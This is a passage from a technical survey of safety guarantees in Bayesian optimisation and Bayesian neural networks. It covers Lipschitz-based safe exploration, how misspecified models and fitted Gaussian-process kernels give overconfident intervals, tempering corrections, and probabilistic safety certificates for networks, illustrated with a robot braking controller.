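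where $E$ is a limit on the size of the noise. The proof takes one line. The true value at $x_t$ is at least $y_t - E$, and by the time one reaches $x$ it can have dropped by at most $L|x_t-x|$. If the robot stops 29 cm short, the noise is at most 2 cm and the slope at most 3 cm per notch, then every setting within $7/3$ notches is safe.

This guarantee has no $\delta$. If the two limits are right, no trial is unsafe, whatever the kernel or norm. LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next, so a poor $\beta$ can waste trials but cannot make one unsafe. On the same 100 functions, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, failed to start in 0.018% of runs, and got 90.9% of the way from the threshold to the optimum, further than any version of SafeOpt in the table. There is no proof that LoSBO will find the optimum, and its inventors suspect that it explores badly in some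 cases.

These results depend on correct limits, which the researchers had because they measured the slope of each function before the run and knew the size of the noise. SafeOpt also needs a slope limit, but LoSBO makes a stronger assumption about the noise. Normal noise has no upper limit, so if engineers set $E$ at three standard deviations, the chance that at least one of 40 measurements is too high by more than $E$ is about 5%. Choosing $E$ therefore brings back a failure probability that the theorem had removed, although engineers can check this probability against repeated measurements at a safe setting.

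The slope limit is harder to check. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest deriving it from physics or a high-fidelity simulation, and leave practitioners to judge case by case whether the result is reliable. Stenger and colleagues call finding such a limit "not trivial", and Tokmak and colleagues consider it about as hard as estimating the norm. Their view is reasonable for estimates from data, because any finite set of measurements gives only a lower bound on the steepest slope, just as it does for the norm. But a brake engineer can argue about whether a slope in centimetres per notch is realistic, which isn't possible with a norm of 10.

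The slope is most likely to exceed the limit at the boundary of the safe region. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose deviation from its resting point is multiplied by a factor $a$ at every step. The system is stable at $a = 0.9999$, where the deviation shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its initial size after 100,000 steps, and unstable at $a = 1.0001$, where it grows about 22,000-fold. Measurements on the stable side would suggest a gentle slope up to the boundary. An engineer who derives $L$ from a simulator therefore has to run it on the unsafe side as well, with the wheels locked and the load shifting, and the limit is only as reliable as the simulator is under those conditions.

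## When the model is wrong: fitted kernels and overconfident posteriors

The Gaussian process bounds took the kernel and the noise level as given. Engineers usually fit both to the same trials, and their choices miss some feature of the real robot. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (Stanton, Maddox and Wilson, 2023) mentions two common cases: a standard kernel that struggles with sudden jumps, and a model that wrongly treats the noise as normal and equally large everywhere. In these cases, Bayes' rule still returns a posterior that looks no different from one based on a correct model.

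### The closest hypothesis

Suppose the measurements $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are independent draws from a density $p_0$, and the model offers densities $p_\theta$, none of which equals $p_0$. For any two hypotheses $\theta$ and $\theta'$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\ln\frac{\pi(\theta\mid y)}{\pi(\theta'\mid y)} = \ln\frac{\pi(\theta)}{\pi(\theta')} + \sum_{i=1}^n \ln\frac{p_\theta(y_i)}{p_{\theta'}(y_i)}.$$

The prior term stays fixed while the sum grows with $n$. Per trial, the sum tends to $D(\theta')-D(\theta)$, where

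$$D(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\Big[\ln\frac{p_0(y)}{p_\theta(y)}\Big]$$

is the relative entropy (or Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the truth and the hypothesis. If one hypothesis is closer than another by 0.1, then after 100 trials the posterior favours it by a factor of about $e^{10}$, or 22,000. Under fairly general conditions, the posterior therefore concentrates on the hypothesis $\theta^*$ with the smallest relative entropy, even if that hypothesis is a poor description of the robot.

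For example, suppose the true average gap is $f(x) = 28 - 12x^2$ cm for settings $x$ between −1 and 1, and the engineers fit a straight line with normal noise of 1 cm. The closest line in relative entropy is the least-squares line, which is flat at 24 cm. After 40 evenly spread trials, the 95% credible interval for the gap at $x = 1$ is roughly 24 ± 0.6 cm. The true gap there is 16 cm, 4 cm below the safety threshold. More trials would only tighten the interval around 24. As Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, but more data generally do not reduce the effect of a misspecified model.

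A plot of the residuals would expose this particular mistake at once, though not a dip between two tested settings.

### The right centre with the wrong width

Even when the closest hypothesis has the right value for the quantity of interest, the posterior can be much too narrow. Suppose the engineers repeat one setting $n$ times and want its average gap. They assume a noise standard deviation of 1 cm, and the true one is 3 cm. With a flat prior, the 95% credible interval is

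$$\bar y \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt n},$$

but the average $\bar y$ varies around the truth with standard deviation $3/\sqrt n$. The interval contains the truth with probability

$$\mathbb{P}\Big[|Z| \le \frac{1.96}{3}\Big] \approx 0.49,$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The sample size has cancelled. With 9 trials the interval extends 0.65 cm to each side and the average is typically off by 1 cm. With 900 trials the two figures are 0.065 cm and 0.1 cm, and the coverage is still 49%. A safety certificate needs only the lower limit, and the one-sided 95% limit holds 71% of the time. Its failure rate is thus 29%, almost six times the allowance.

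This is a case of an example by Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, who point out that the coverage can come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 depending on the true noise. Their theorem covers smooth models with a fixed number of parameters. If the model is correct, a classical result named after Bernstein and von Mises makes credible sets valid confidence sets in large samples. If it is wrong, the posterior is still approximately normal and centred on an estimate of $\theta^*$, but two covariance matrices that used to agree now differ:

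$$\text{posterior: } \frac{1}{n}V^{-1}, \qquad \text{actual error of the estimate: } \frac{1}{n}V^{-1}DV^{-1}.$$

Here $V$ is the curvature of the relative entropy at $\theta^*$, and $D$ is the variance of the derivative of the log-likelihood for one measurement. Statisticians call the second matrix the sandwich covariance because $D$ sits between two copies of $V^{-1}$. In the example above, $V = 1$ and $D = 9$. The posterior width uses only $V$, which depends on the assumed noise, whereas $D$ reflects how much the measurements actually scatter.

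Fitting the noise level to the data would fix this example, but not one in which the noise varies with the load. Suppose 80% of trials use a standard load, with a noise standard deviation of 1 cm, and the rest are split equally between a light and a heavy load, with 5 cm. The engineers fit a straight line in the load, which matches the true relation, but they assume a single noise level. They find the correct average noise variance, $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 25 = 5.8$ cm², and the posterior variance of the average gap is correct at $5.8/n$. The posterior variance of the slope is $5.8/(0.2n) = 29/n$, but the actual variance of the estimate is $25/(0.2n) = 125/n$, because only the noisy trials carry information about the slope. The 95% interval for the slope therefore covers the true value about 65% of the time.

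### Gaussian processes with a fitted kernel

A Gaussian process can follow curves that a straight line cannot, but while its kernel is fixed, its error bars don't depend on the measured values. The usual remedy is to choose the kernel settings that maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the whole model gives to the observed data. The measured values then affect the width of the error bars through the fitted length scale and overall scale.

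Hadji and Szábo (2019) studied whether the resulting credible sets contain the truth in *Can We Trust Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification from Gaussian Process Priors*. They represent the unknown function by coefficients $f_1, f_2, \dots$ on waves of increasing frequency, and observe each coefficient with noise of variance $1/n$. This is a standard idealisation of regression in which $n$ corresponds to the number of trials. Their prior closely imitates the squared exponential kernel. Under it, the coefficients are independent and normal, and $f_i$ has variance $a^{-1}e^{-i/a}$, where a larger $a$ corresponds to a shorter length scale. They choose $a$ by maximum likelihood.

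The theorem concerns "self-similar" functions, whose coefficients shrink at a steady polynomial rate, neither faster nor slower:

$$m \le i^{1+2\beta} f_i^2 \le M \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The number $\beta$ measures smoothness. Let $\hat C_n(L_n)$ be the credible ball around the posterior mean after multiplying its radius by $L_n$. If $L_n$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\ln n}$, then

$$\sup_{f \text{ self-similar}} \mathbb{P}_f\big[f \in \hat C_n(L_n)\big] \to 0.$$

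The coverage tends to zero for every function in the class, even if the user widens the set by any constant factor or by a factor that grows slowly enough.

A rough calculation shows where $\sqrt{\ln n}$ comes from. The posterior in effect keeps the first $I$ coefficients and sets the rest to zero. Each kept coefficient has variance about $1/n$, so the squared radius is about $I/n$. The dropped coefficients contribute a squared error of about $I^{-2\beta}$. The ratio of squared error to squared radius is therefore about $n I^{-(1+2\beta)}$, which would stay constant if $I$ were $n^{1/(1+2\beta)}$. By Hadji and Szábo's bounds, maximum likelihood gives an $I$ that is too small by a factor of about $(\ln n)^{1/(1+2\beta)}$, which makes the ratio about $\ln n$. The true function then lies about $\sqrt{\ln n}$ radii from the centre. The fitted curve is too smooth because the prior variances fall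 exponentially while the true coefficients fall only polynomially.

The logarithm grows so slowly that $\sqrt{\ln n}$ is only 2.6 at 1,000 trials, so the theorem alone is not alarming at that scale. The simulations are more worrying. Hadji and Szábo generated noisy measurements of one fixed function at random points, fitted a squared exponential kernel with a standard software package, and counted over 100 repetitions how often the 95% interval contained the true value. The table gives the results at the function's highest point.

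| Method | Coverage, n = 100 | Coverage, n = 500 | Coverage, n = 1,000 | Average width, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel fitted by maximum likelihood | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0.18 |
| Same, interval widened by ln n | 96% | 98% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Same, fitted a multiplied by ln n | 35% | 55% | 50% | 0.43 |

At another point, the ordinary method's coverage fell from 84% to 57% as data accumulated, while at a third it stayed between 92% and 98%. A check that averaged coverage over the whole range could therefore miss the problem. Oversmoothing flattens sharp peaks and troughs, so its errors are largest there. For the braking controller, the trough is the setting with the smallest gap, where overestimating the gap matters most.

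The second and third rows are the two repairs that Hadji and Szábo propose, and each needs an extra condition on the unknown function. Widening the credible ball by a constant times $\ln n$ works for functions with a "polished tail". This means that once $N$ is large enough, the energy (the sum of squares) of all coefficients from number $N$ onwards is at most a fixed multiple $c$ of the energy in the block from $N$ to $\rho N$, where $\rho$ is also fixed:

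$$f_N^2 + f_{N+1}^2 + f_{N+2}^2 + \cdots \;\le\; c\,\big(f_N^2 + \cdots + f_{\rho N}^2\big).$$

Multiplying the fitted $a$ by $\ln n$ undoes the oversmoothing and gives much narrower sets. The proof for this repair applies to self-similar functions and again requires widening the set by a constant. For both repairs, the constant must be large enough for the class of functions, but the theorems do not give its value. The simulations used no extra constant, which may be why the second repair still missed the peak half the time. The theorems also concern the distance between whole functions, so they do not guarantee coverage at each point.

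If a function's coefficients shrink exponentially, it suits the prior, and a constant widening is enough for the coverage to tend to 1. A braking curve with a kink where the wheels begin to lock doesn't have exponentially shrinking coefficients, so this result doesn't apply to it.

### Fitting the scale to noiseless data

Results are milder for rougher kernels and exact measurements. Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, keep the shape of the kernel fixed and fit only its overall scale $\sigma$. With $N$ exact values of a fixed function, the maximum likelihood estimate is

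$$\hat\sigma = \frac{\|s_N\|_k}{\sqrt N},$$

where $s_N$ is the fitted curve and $\|\cdot\|_k$ is the kernel's norm from the previous section. If the true function has finite norm, its error at any point is at most $\|f\|_k$ times the unscaled standard deviation. Dividing by the fitted standard deviation gives

$$\frac{\text{error}}{\text{fitted standard deviation}} \le \sqrt N\,\frac{\|f\|_k}{\|s_N\|_k}.$$

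The norm of the fitted curve cannot shrink to zero if the data include a point where $f$ is nonzero. The error can therefore outgrow the error bar by a factor of at most about $\sqrt N$. For Matérn kernels, a common family with limited smoothness, Karvonen and colleagues prove nearly the same limit for functions rougher than the kernel assumes.

Without fitting, the mismatch could be far worse. For a one-dimensional function with smoothness 1 and a kernel of smoothness 3, Karvonen and colleagues' bound on the ratio for the function's integral grows like $N^2$ if the scale is fixed. Going from 10 to 1,000 points multiplies that bound by 10,000, whereas with a fitted scale the bound grows by a factor of about 10, ignoring logarithms. They describe the fitted model as "slowly" overconfident at worst, but if the ratio did grow like $\sqrt N$, an interval of any fixed number of standard deviations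 would eventually miss the truth. Their experiments suggest that the ratio grows more slowly than this, and they prove that for very smooth functions the intervals become far too wide. The analysis does not cover fitted length scales, which most engineers also use.

### Why a band cannot be honest and always as narrow as possible

A better fitting rule would not remove the difficulty. Call a confidence set honest if it covers every function in a large class with the stated probability,

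$$\inf_{f} \mathbb{P}_f\big[f \in \hat C_n\big] \ge 1-\alpha,$$

and adaptive if, for each smoothness $\beta$, its size also shrinks at the best rate possible for functions of that smoothness, $n^{-\beta/(1+2\beta)}$. It has long been known that no procedure can do both over a wide range of smoothness levels, whether or not it is Bayesian.

For smoothness levels 1 and 3, the best rates are $n^{-1/3}$ and $n^{-3/7}$. With a million measurements these are 0.01 and 0.0027, up to constants. An adaptive procedure must issue a set of the smaller size when the true function is a smooth curve. But a fine ripple of smoothness 1 added to that curve can be larger than 0.0027 and still too faint for a million noisy measurements to reveal. Nobody can reliably tell the two functions' datasets apart, so the procedure issues the same small set for both and misses the rippled function. To cover both functions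 reliably, it would have to issue a wide set even when the data look perfectly smooth.

The polished-tail condition avoids this problem by excluding such ripples, since it requires the visible waves to indicate how large the invisible ones are. Data cannot confirm the condition, because the functions it excludes look the same in the data as functions it allows. An engineer may have mechanical reasons to accept it, and those reasons belong in the certificate's list of assumptions.

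*On the Inference of Applying Gaussian Process Modeling to a Deterministic Function* (Wang, 2020) proves that a similar conflict arises for a fixed function with finite norm when the kernel variance is fitted by maximum likelihood. With noisy data, no choice of the smoothing parameter gives both reliable intervals and predictions that converge as fast as they could.

### Allowing for unknown kernel settings

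Engineers can use a range of plausible length scales instead of trusting one fitted value. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (Capone, Lederer and Hirche, 2022) starts with a prior over length scales, computes the posterior, and picks limits $\vartheta'$ and $\vartheta''$ that enclose at least $1-\delta$ of the posterior probability. The band is centred on the prediction from a fitted length scale, but its width comes from the shortest plausible one, $\vartheta'$, for which uncertainty grows fastest away from the data. If a band for a known length scale would hold with probability $1-\rho$, the new one holds with probability $(1-\delta)(1-\rho)$. When $\delta$ and $\rho$ are both 5%, that is about 90%.

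The theorem treats the function as a draw from a Gaussian process whose length scale is itself drawn from the prior, so it covers uncertainty about the length scale but not a kernel of the wrong type. Its multiplier on the posterior standard deviation is also very large, because it includes the term $2\|y\|/\sigma_n$, where $\|y\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared measurements and $\sigma_n$ is the noise standard deviation. For 50 measurements, each about ten times the size of the noise, this term alone is $2 \times 10 \times \sqrt{50} \approx 141$.

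Capone and colleagues call the theoretical values impractical and set the squared multiplier to 2 in their experiments. Their band therefore extends about 1.4 standard deviations to each side, and a normal variable falls outside it 16% of the time. They compared this band with those from an ordinary Gaussian process, which uses the single best-fitting kernel, and a fully Bayesian one, which averages over kernel settings. The table shows the share of test points outside each band.

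| Dataset and number of training points | Capone and colleagues | Ordinary | Fully Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, 50 | 19% | 41% | 36% |
| Boston house prices, 450 | 35% | 48% | 44% |
| Mauna Loa CO₂ record, 50 | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Wine quality, 200 | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Sarcos robot arm, 850 | 8% | 98% | 76% |
| Sarcos robot arm, 10,000 | 1% | 97% | not run |

On the robot arm data, the ordinary error bars were almost useless, and more than ten times as much data did not help. Averaging over kernel settings helped only a little. Using the shortest plausible length scale was much safer, and it requires little enough computation to recommend as a default. But the house-price results got worse with more data for all three methods, and 35% is a high failure rate for a band designed to be cautious. The experiments used a multiplier about a hundredth of what the theorem would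 typically require, so the table shows how well the idea works in practice but does not test the 90% certificate.

### Tempering and sandwich corrections

The general remedies do not depend on Gaussian processes. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$, called the learning rate:

$$\pi_\eta(\theta\mid y) \propto \pi(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta)^\eta.$$

A rate below 1 gives the data less weight and widens the posterior. In the example of the average gap, the centre stays the same and the variance becomes $1/(\eta n)$, so $\eta = 1/9$ restores exactly 95% coverage.

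One rate is usually not enough for several unknowns. In the example with uneven noise, the right rate is $\eta = 29/125 \approx 0.23$ for the slope but $\eta = 1$ for the average gap. Using 0.23 for both makes the interval for the average gap more than twice as wide as necessary. *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* reports the same difficulty in simulations from 2026, where multiplying a calibrated rate by up to 4 caused substantial undercoverage at a sample size of 1,000, and the effect was worse for some parameters than others. Jewson describes methods that avoid this problem by replacing or reshaping the log-likelihood so that the posterior covariance matches the entire sandwich matrix. These methods seem better than using a single rate when the model has few parameters and there is plenty of independent data.

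Someone also has to choose the rate. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (2026) resamples the data to look for the rate at which credible sets reach their stated coverage. Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, derives a formula for the rate that brings the posterior close to a normal distribution with a sandwich-type covariance, and finds that it tends to reduce undercoverage. Both methods target the closest hypothesis in the model, so in the straight-line example they would give a well-calibrated interval around 24 cm at a setting where the actual gap is 16 cm.

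Other ways of choosing the rate can go badly wrong. In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) simulated a regression in which the model left out one relevant variable. The omission made the true noise variance twice the assumed variance, so a rate of 1/2 would have given the right width at every sample size. Bayesian cross-validation, which picks the rate that best predicts held-out points, chose rates that fell roughly as $1/n$. It probably widened the posterior to make up for the noise missing from the predictions, which requires a posterior that never narrows. Some tuning methods instead chose an infinite rate in a fixed share of datasets, which shrinks the posterior to a single point with no uncertainty. A standard check of model fit may not reveal a bad choice. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*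 (2026) proves that in the basic linear model with normal noise, a check once proposed for choosing the rate cannot distinguish one rate from another.

Tempering also does little to improve a certificate about the next run. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) cites a result that, for any bounded rate, the predictions from a tempered posterior converge in large samples to those of the single best-fitting hypothesis. If the engineers assume noise of 1 cm when it is 3 cm, a rate of 1/9 corrects the interval for the average gap. But after 100 trials, their 95% interval for the next stop still covers only about half of all stops.

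The posterior can also fail to settle on the closest hypothesis at any practical sample size. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) simulated data whose true curve was zero everywhere. They tossed a fair coin for each point. If it landed heads, the input was random and the output was normal noise; if tails, both were exactly zero. The model contained the true curve along with polynomials of up to degree 50, but assumed equal noise everywhere. With 100 points, the posterior overfitted badly, although about half of the points lay exactly on the true curve. In related experiments, it moved towards increasingly complex models as data accumulated.

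This happens because a mixture can fit data that no single hypothesis in the model can. When many wiggly polynomials agree near zero and disagree elsewhere, their combined forecast resembles noise that is small in one place and large in another. That forecast scores well even though each polynomial predicts poorly on its own. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, therefore chooses the learning rate by the average score of individual hypotheses drawn from the posterior. Here it chose a rate of about 0.4 and recovered the true curve well. They leave open how often real data behave like this, but uneven noise is common enough that this failure is worth checking for.

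Jewson's review also covers methods that replace the log-likelihood with a loss that is less sensitive to outliers. These methods suit data with recording errors, but they are risky for a safety certificate because the outliers may be the failures. If the brakes lock on 2% of runs, a robust loss can estimate the typical gap accurately by giving those runs almost no weight.

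## Bayesian neural networks: certificates and calibration

A warehouse robot that steers by camera needs a model that takes in thousands of pixel values at once, and engineers usually choose a neural network for this. An ordinary network computes an output $f^w(x)$ from an input $x$ and a long list $w$ of numerical weights, and training settles on one list. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over all possible lists. The engineers start with a prior $p(w)$, and the training data $\mathcal{D}$ turn it into a posterior,

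$$p(w\mid\mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)}{\int p(\mathcal{D}\mid w')\,p(w')\,dw'}.$$

Every draw from this posterior is an ordinary network. If all the drawn networks predict a 50% chance of collision, the uncertainty is aleatoric. If half predict 0% and half predict 100%, the average prediction is still 50%, but the uncertainty is epistemic.

### Approximating the posterior

Nobody can compute the integral in the denominator exactly for a realistic network. Even a small network with four inputs, 512 hidden units and nine outputs has 7,177 weights, and trying just two values for each would take about $10^{2160}$ evaluations. Engineers therefore approximate the posterior with a distribution $q(w)$, and four kinds of approximation are common.

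Variational inference approximates the posterior with the closest distribution $q$ from a simple family, usually normal distributions in which all weights are independent. Closeness is usually measured by the relative entropy of $q$ with respect to the posterior. This heavily penalises a $q$ that puts probability where the posterior has almost none, but only lightly penalises one that misses regions where the posterior has some probability, so the approximation tends to be too narrow. For example, if the true posterior of two weights is normal with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, the best independent approximation gives each weight a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is 0.31 when $\rho = 0.95$.

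Monte Carlo dropout switches off hidden units at random, both in training and when the network makes predictions, and uses the spread of repeated predictions as an estimate of uncertainty. The spread depends partly on the dropout rate, which engineers choose. A deep ensemble is a small set of networks, often five, that engineers train from different random starting points and treat as draws from the posterior.

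Hamiltonian Monte Carlo simulates a particle moving through the space of weights so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The method assumes no particular shape for the posterior, but the simulation can take a very long time to reach those proportions. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran it on image classifiers, using 512 specialised processors and the full training set at every step. They meant the results as a reference for judging methods that need less computation.

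### Adding up the safe weights

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, showed how to turn an approximate posterior into a certificate. The user chooses a set $T$ of inputs and a set $S$ of safe outputs. The quantity to bound is

$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,S) = \mathbb{P}_{w\sim q}\big[f^w(x)\in S\ \text{ for every } x\in T\big].$$

This is a uniform statement, and the only random quantity is $w$, so the inputs need no distribution. If $H$ is the set of all weight lists for which the network is safe on the whole of $T$, then

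$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,S) = \int_H q(w)\,dw.$$

$H$ has a complicated shape, but the probability of any part of it under $q$ is a lower bound on the probability of the whole. For example, a toy network for the braking controller has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and predicts a gap of $f(x) = v\max(0, ux)$ cm at setting $x$. The inputs are the settings from 1 to 1.2, and an output is safe if it is at least 20 cm. Under $q$, the weights are independent and normal, $u$ with mean 5 and $v$ with mean 6, both with a standard deviation of 0.5.

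One box of weights has $u$ between 4 and 6 and $v$ between 5 and 7. The smallest gap that any network in the box predicts is $5 \times 4 \times 1 = 20$ cm, so the whole box is safe. Each weight's range extends two standard deviations on either side of its mean and holds 95.45% of that weight's probability, so the box holds $0.9545^2$, or 91.1%. A second box, with $u$ between 5 and 7 and $v$ between 4 and 5, is also safe and adds 1.1%. The certificate is then "safe with probability at least 92.2%". The exact value of $P_{\text{safe}}$ is about 99.7%, and more boxes would bring the bound closer to it.

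For a real network, the algorithm finds the boxes by trial and error.

1. Draw a list of weights from $q$ and widen it into a box by adding a margin to each weight.
2. Work out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values that each unit can take for any input in $T$ and any weights in the box.
3. Keep the box if the resulting range of outputs lies inside $S$.
4. Repeat many times, merge boxes that overlap, and add up the probability that $q$ gives to the boxes.

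The layer-by-layer ranges in step 2 are usually wider than the true ones, because the method combines worst cases that may not occur together. This can cause the algorithm to reject a safe box but never to accept an unsafe one.

Wicker and colleagues applied the method to a network that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. They trained it by variational inference on roughly 5 million examples, and it gave correct advice in 91% of test cases. For one region of encounters that they picked, they certified with probability at least 0.979 that the network's top advice would be "descend" throughout. The certificate covers only that region and does not make the network any more accurate elsewhere.

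The regions can also be very small. On images of handwritten digits, the method certified more than half of 100 test images with probability above 0.9 for a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. For networks of that depth, the certificate covered changes of up to 0.001 per pixel, which is about a quarter of one grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

The boxes are hard to find for large networks. For one box to hold 97% of the posterior of a network with 7,177 independent weights, each weight's interval must hold 99.9996% of its probability, or about 4.6 standard deviations on each side. Every network in that box must be provably safe. In *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) expand boxes step by step using the network's gradient and obtain bounds up to 40% tighter than earlier methods.

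A system usually acts on the average of the drawn networks' predictions, and *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) bounds that average as well. If the safe boxes hold 92% of the posterior, and every network in them gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.99, the average probability of the right answer is at least $0.92 \times 0.99 \approx 0.91$, even if the networks in the other 8% give it a probability of zero.

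### A share of the model's own belief

In the toy network, the certificate can change even if the robot stays the same. The first box would hold 99.99% of the probability if the standard deviations under $q$ were 0.25 instead of 0.5, and 46.6% if they were 1. The proof is equally valid in all three cases. Trials at these settings would also reveal little more than the product $uv$, so the true posterior would be a curved ridge along which $u$ rises as $v$ falls. No normal distribution that treats $u$ and $v$ as independent can represent this ridge.

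So the certificate bounds a share of the posterior probability, computed under an approximation $q$. This is a Bayesian credible probability, so it depends on the prior and the model, and using $q$ adds a further assumption. If $q$ is too narrow, the certificate will often be higher, because boxes around the mean then hold more of the probability. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, calls Bayesian learning a "best-effort method" whose reliability is only empirical. That description is fair even when a formal proof follows, because the proof takes $q$ as given.

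### From one prediction to a whole run

A robot uses its model repeatedly, feeding each predicted position into the next prediction. *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) extended the certificates to these repeated predictions. The target is the usual one, that with probability above $1-\delta$ the robot reaches a goal region $G$ within $N$ steps and stays in a safe region until then. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues developed the method further in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023).

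The calculation runs backwards from the goal. It divides the possible states (positions and velocities) into small cells and gives each cell $c$ a lower bound $K_k(c)$ on the probability of success from step $k$. At the last step, the bound is 1 in the goal and 0 elsewhere. For an earlier step and a safe cell outside the goal, choose a level $v$ and find boxes of weights that carry every state in the cell into cells whose next bound is at least $v$. The new bound is

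$$K_k(c) = v \cdot \eta^n \cdot \int_{\text{safe boxes}} q(w)\,dw,$$

where $\eta$ is the probability that the noise in one coordinate stays within the limit used in the check, and $n$ is the number of coordinates. Ignoring noise, if 95% of the posterior carries the robot from one cell into the goal, that cell gets 0.95. A cell one step further back, with the same share, gets $0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.90$.

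In simulation, Wicker and colleagues steered a point mass around obstacles and approximated the posterior with both Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and variational inference. They certified two policies, one learned in the ordinary way and one optimised for a high certificate. The table gives the results for one obstacle layout.

| Policy | Posterior approximation | Average certified probability | Simulated runs that succeeded |
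|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.212 | 79% |
| Learned | Variational inference | 0.399 | 83% |
| Optimised | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.789 | 94% |
| Optimised | Variational inference | 0.762 | 100% |

For the learned policies, variational inference gave nearly twice the certified probability, with epistemic uncertainty 5 to 10 times smaller. Wicker and colleagues attribute the higher probability to variational inference's known tendency to underestimate uncertainty. The difference disappeared for the optimised policies, so a narrower posterior does not always give a higher certified probability.

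The probability in these certificates is for a model that draws new weights at every time step, as the 2023 paper states, but a real robot has one set of dynamics for the whole run. Suppose a robot drifts 1 mm per step, always in the same direction, but the engineers don't know whether that is left or right, and there is a wall 50 mm away on each side. The real robot will hit a wall at step 50. If the model picks the direction afresh at each step, the drifts mostly cancel, and the probability of touching a wall within 100 steps is less than one in a million. A certificate could therefore be almost 100% for a robot that is certain to crash. In other cases redrawing makes the certificate too low, because it treats failures with a single cause as independent.

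*Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025) avoids this by defining safety over a single draw of the unknown parameter that governs the true dynamics. The controller must keep the system safe for every parameter value in a credible set with posterior probability $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the allowed probability of failure. This definition seems better for epistemic uncertainty, which does not average out during a run.

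### How well calibrated the networks are

Since the certificates take the model's belief as given, a natural check is whether that belief is calibrated. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts $N$ predictions into bins by their stated probability and averages the gaps,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{observed frequency in bin } m - \text{average stated probability in bin } m\big|,$$

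where $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. The forecaster who gave every action the same 0.1% chance of collision would score a perfect zero, so researchers also report the log loss, the average of minus the log of the probability given to what actually happened. Both are averages over the test data, so a small number of unusual cases hardly affects the calibration error, however bad the predictions for them are.

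Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, therefore also tested networks on shifted data. They compared ordinary networks, dropout, ensembles and variational inference on images, text and advertising clicks, corrupting or shifting the test data by increasing amounts. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew. Ensembles performed best under shift, and five members gave most of the benefit.

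In the full-batch study by Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which approximates the posterior more closely, beat ordinary training and ensembles on familiar data but was less robust on shifted data. In one test in the follow-up, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), the Bayesian average classified 44% of the most strongly pixelated images correctly, compared with 69% for a single network at the posterior's peak.

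Their explanation can be illustrated with a corner pixel that is black in every training image. Because its value is always zero, its weight affects no training prediction, and the weight's posterior is the same as its prior. Ordinary training, which penalises large weights, shrinks this weight to zero. But each network drawn from the posterior has a random weight for the pixel, which affects the network's predictions when the pixel is no longer black. With 100 such pixels at a brightness of 0.5 and a prior standard deviation of 1, the input to a hidden unit gains noise with a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{100} = 5$. The posterior is correct in this case, and the prior causes the problem.

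### Near-certain answers far from the data

More recently, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, generated data for which they knew the true probabilities. Each point lay in a plane and belonged to one of two classes. Both classes were symmetric around the centre, but one spread further out. Most points lay within a radius of 30 in one dataset and 20 in the other. They trained six kinds of model on 250 to 10,000 points. Four were neural methods, including an ensemble and dropout, and one was a Gaussian process. They did not test variational inference or Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

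Near the training data, all six methods were reasonably well calibrated. At radii of 80 and beyond, most of the neural methods gave one class a probability of about 100%, with almost no uncertainty. The Gaussian process's probabilities stayed near 50%, with high uncertainty.

The networks' behaviour follows from how they are built. Their hidden units compute $\max(0,z)$, a function called a rectified linear unit or ReLU, so the network as a whole is a patchwork of linear functions. On a straight path away from the data, there is a last boundary between patches. Beyond it, the log-odds of a class are $a + br$ at distance $r$, and its probability is

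$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+br)}},$$

which tends to 0 or 1 unless $b$ is exactly zero. An ensemble averages several such curves. If all the slopes $b$ have the same sign, both the average and every member tend to the same extreme, and the disagreement vanishes. The Gaussian process instead returns to its prior mean far from the data, here log-odds of zero, which correspond to 50%.

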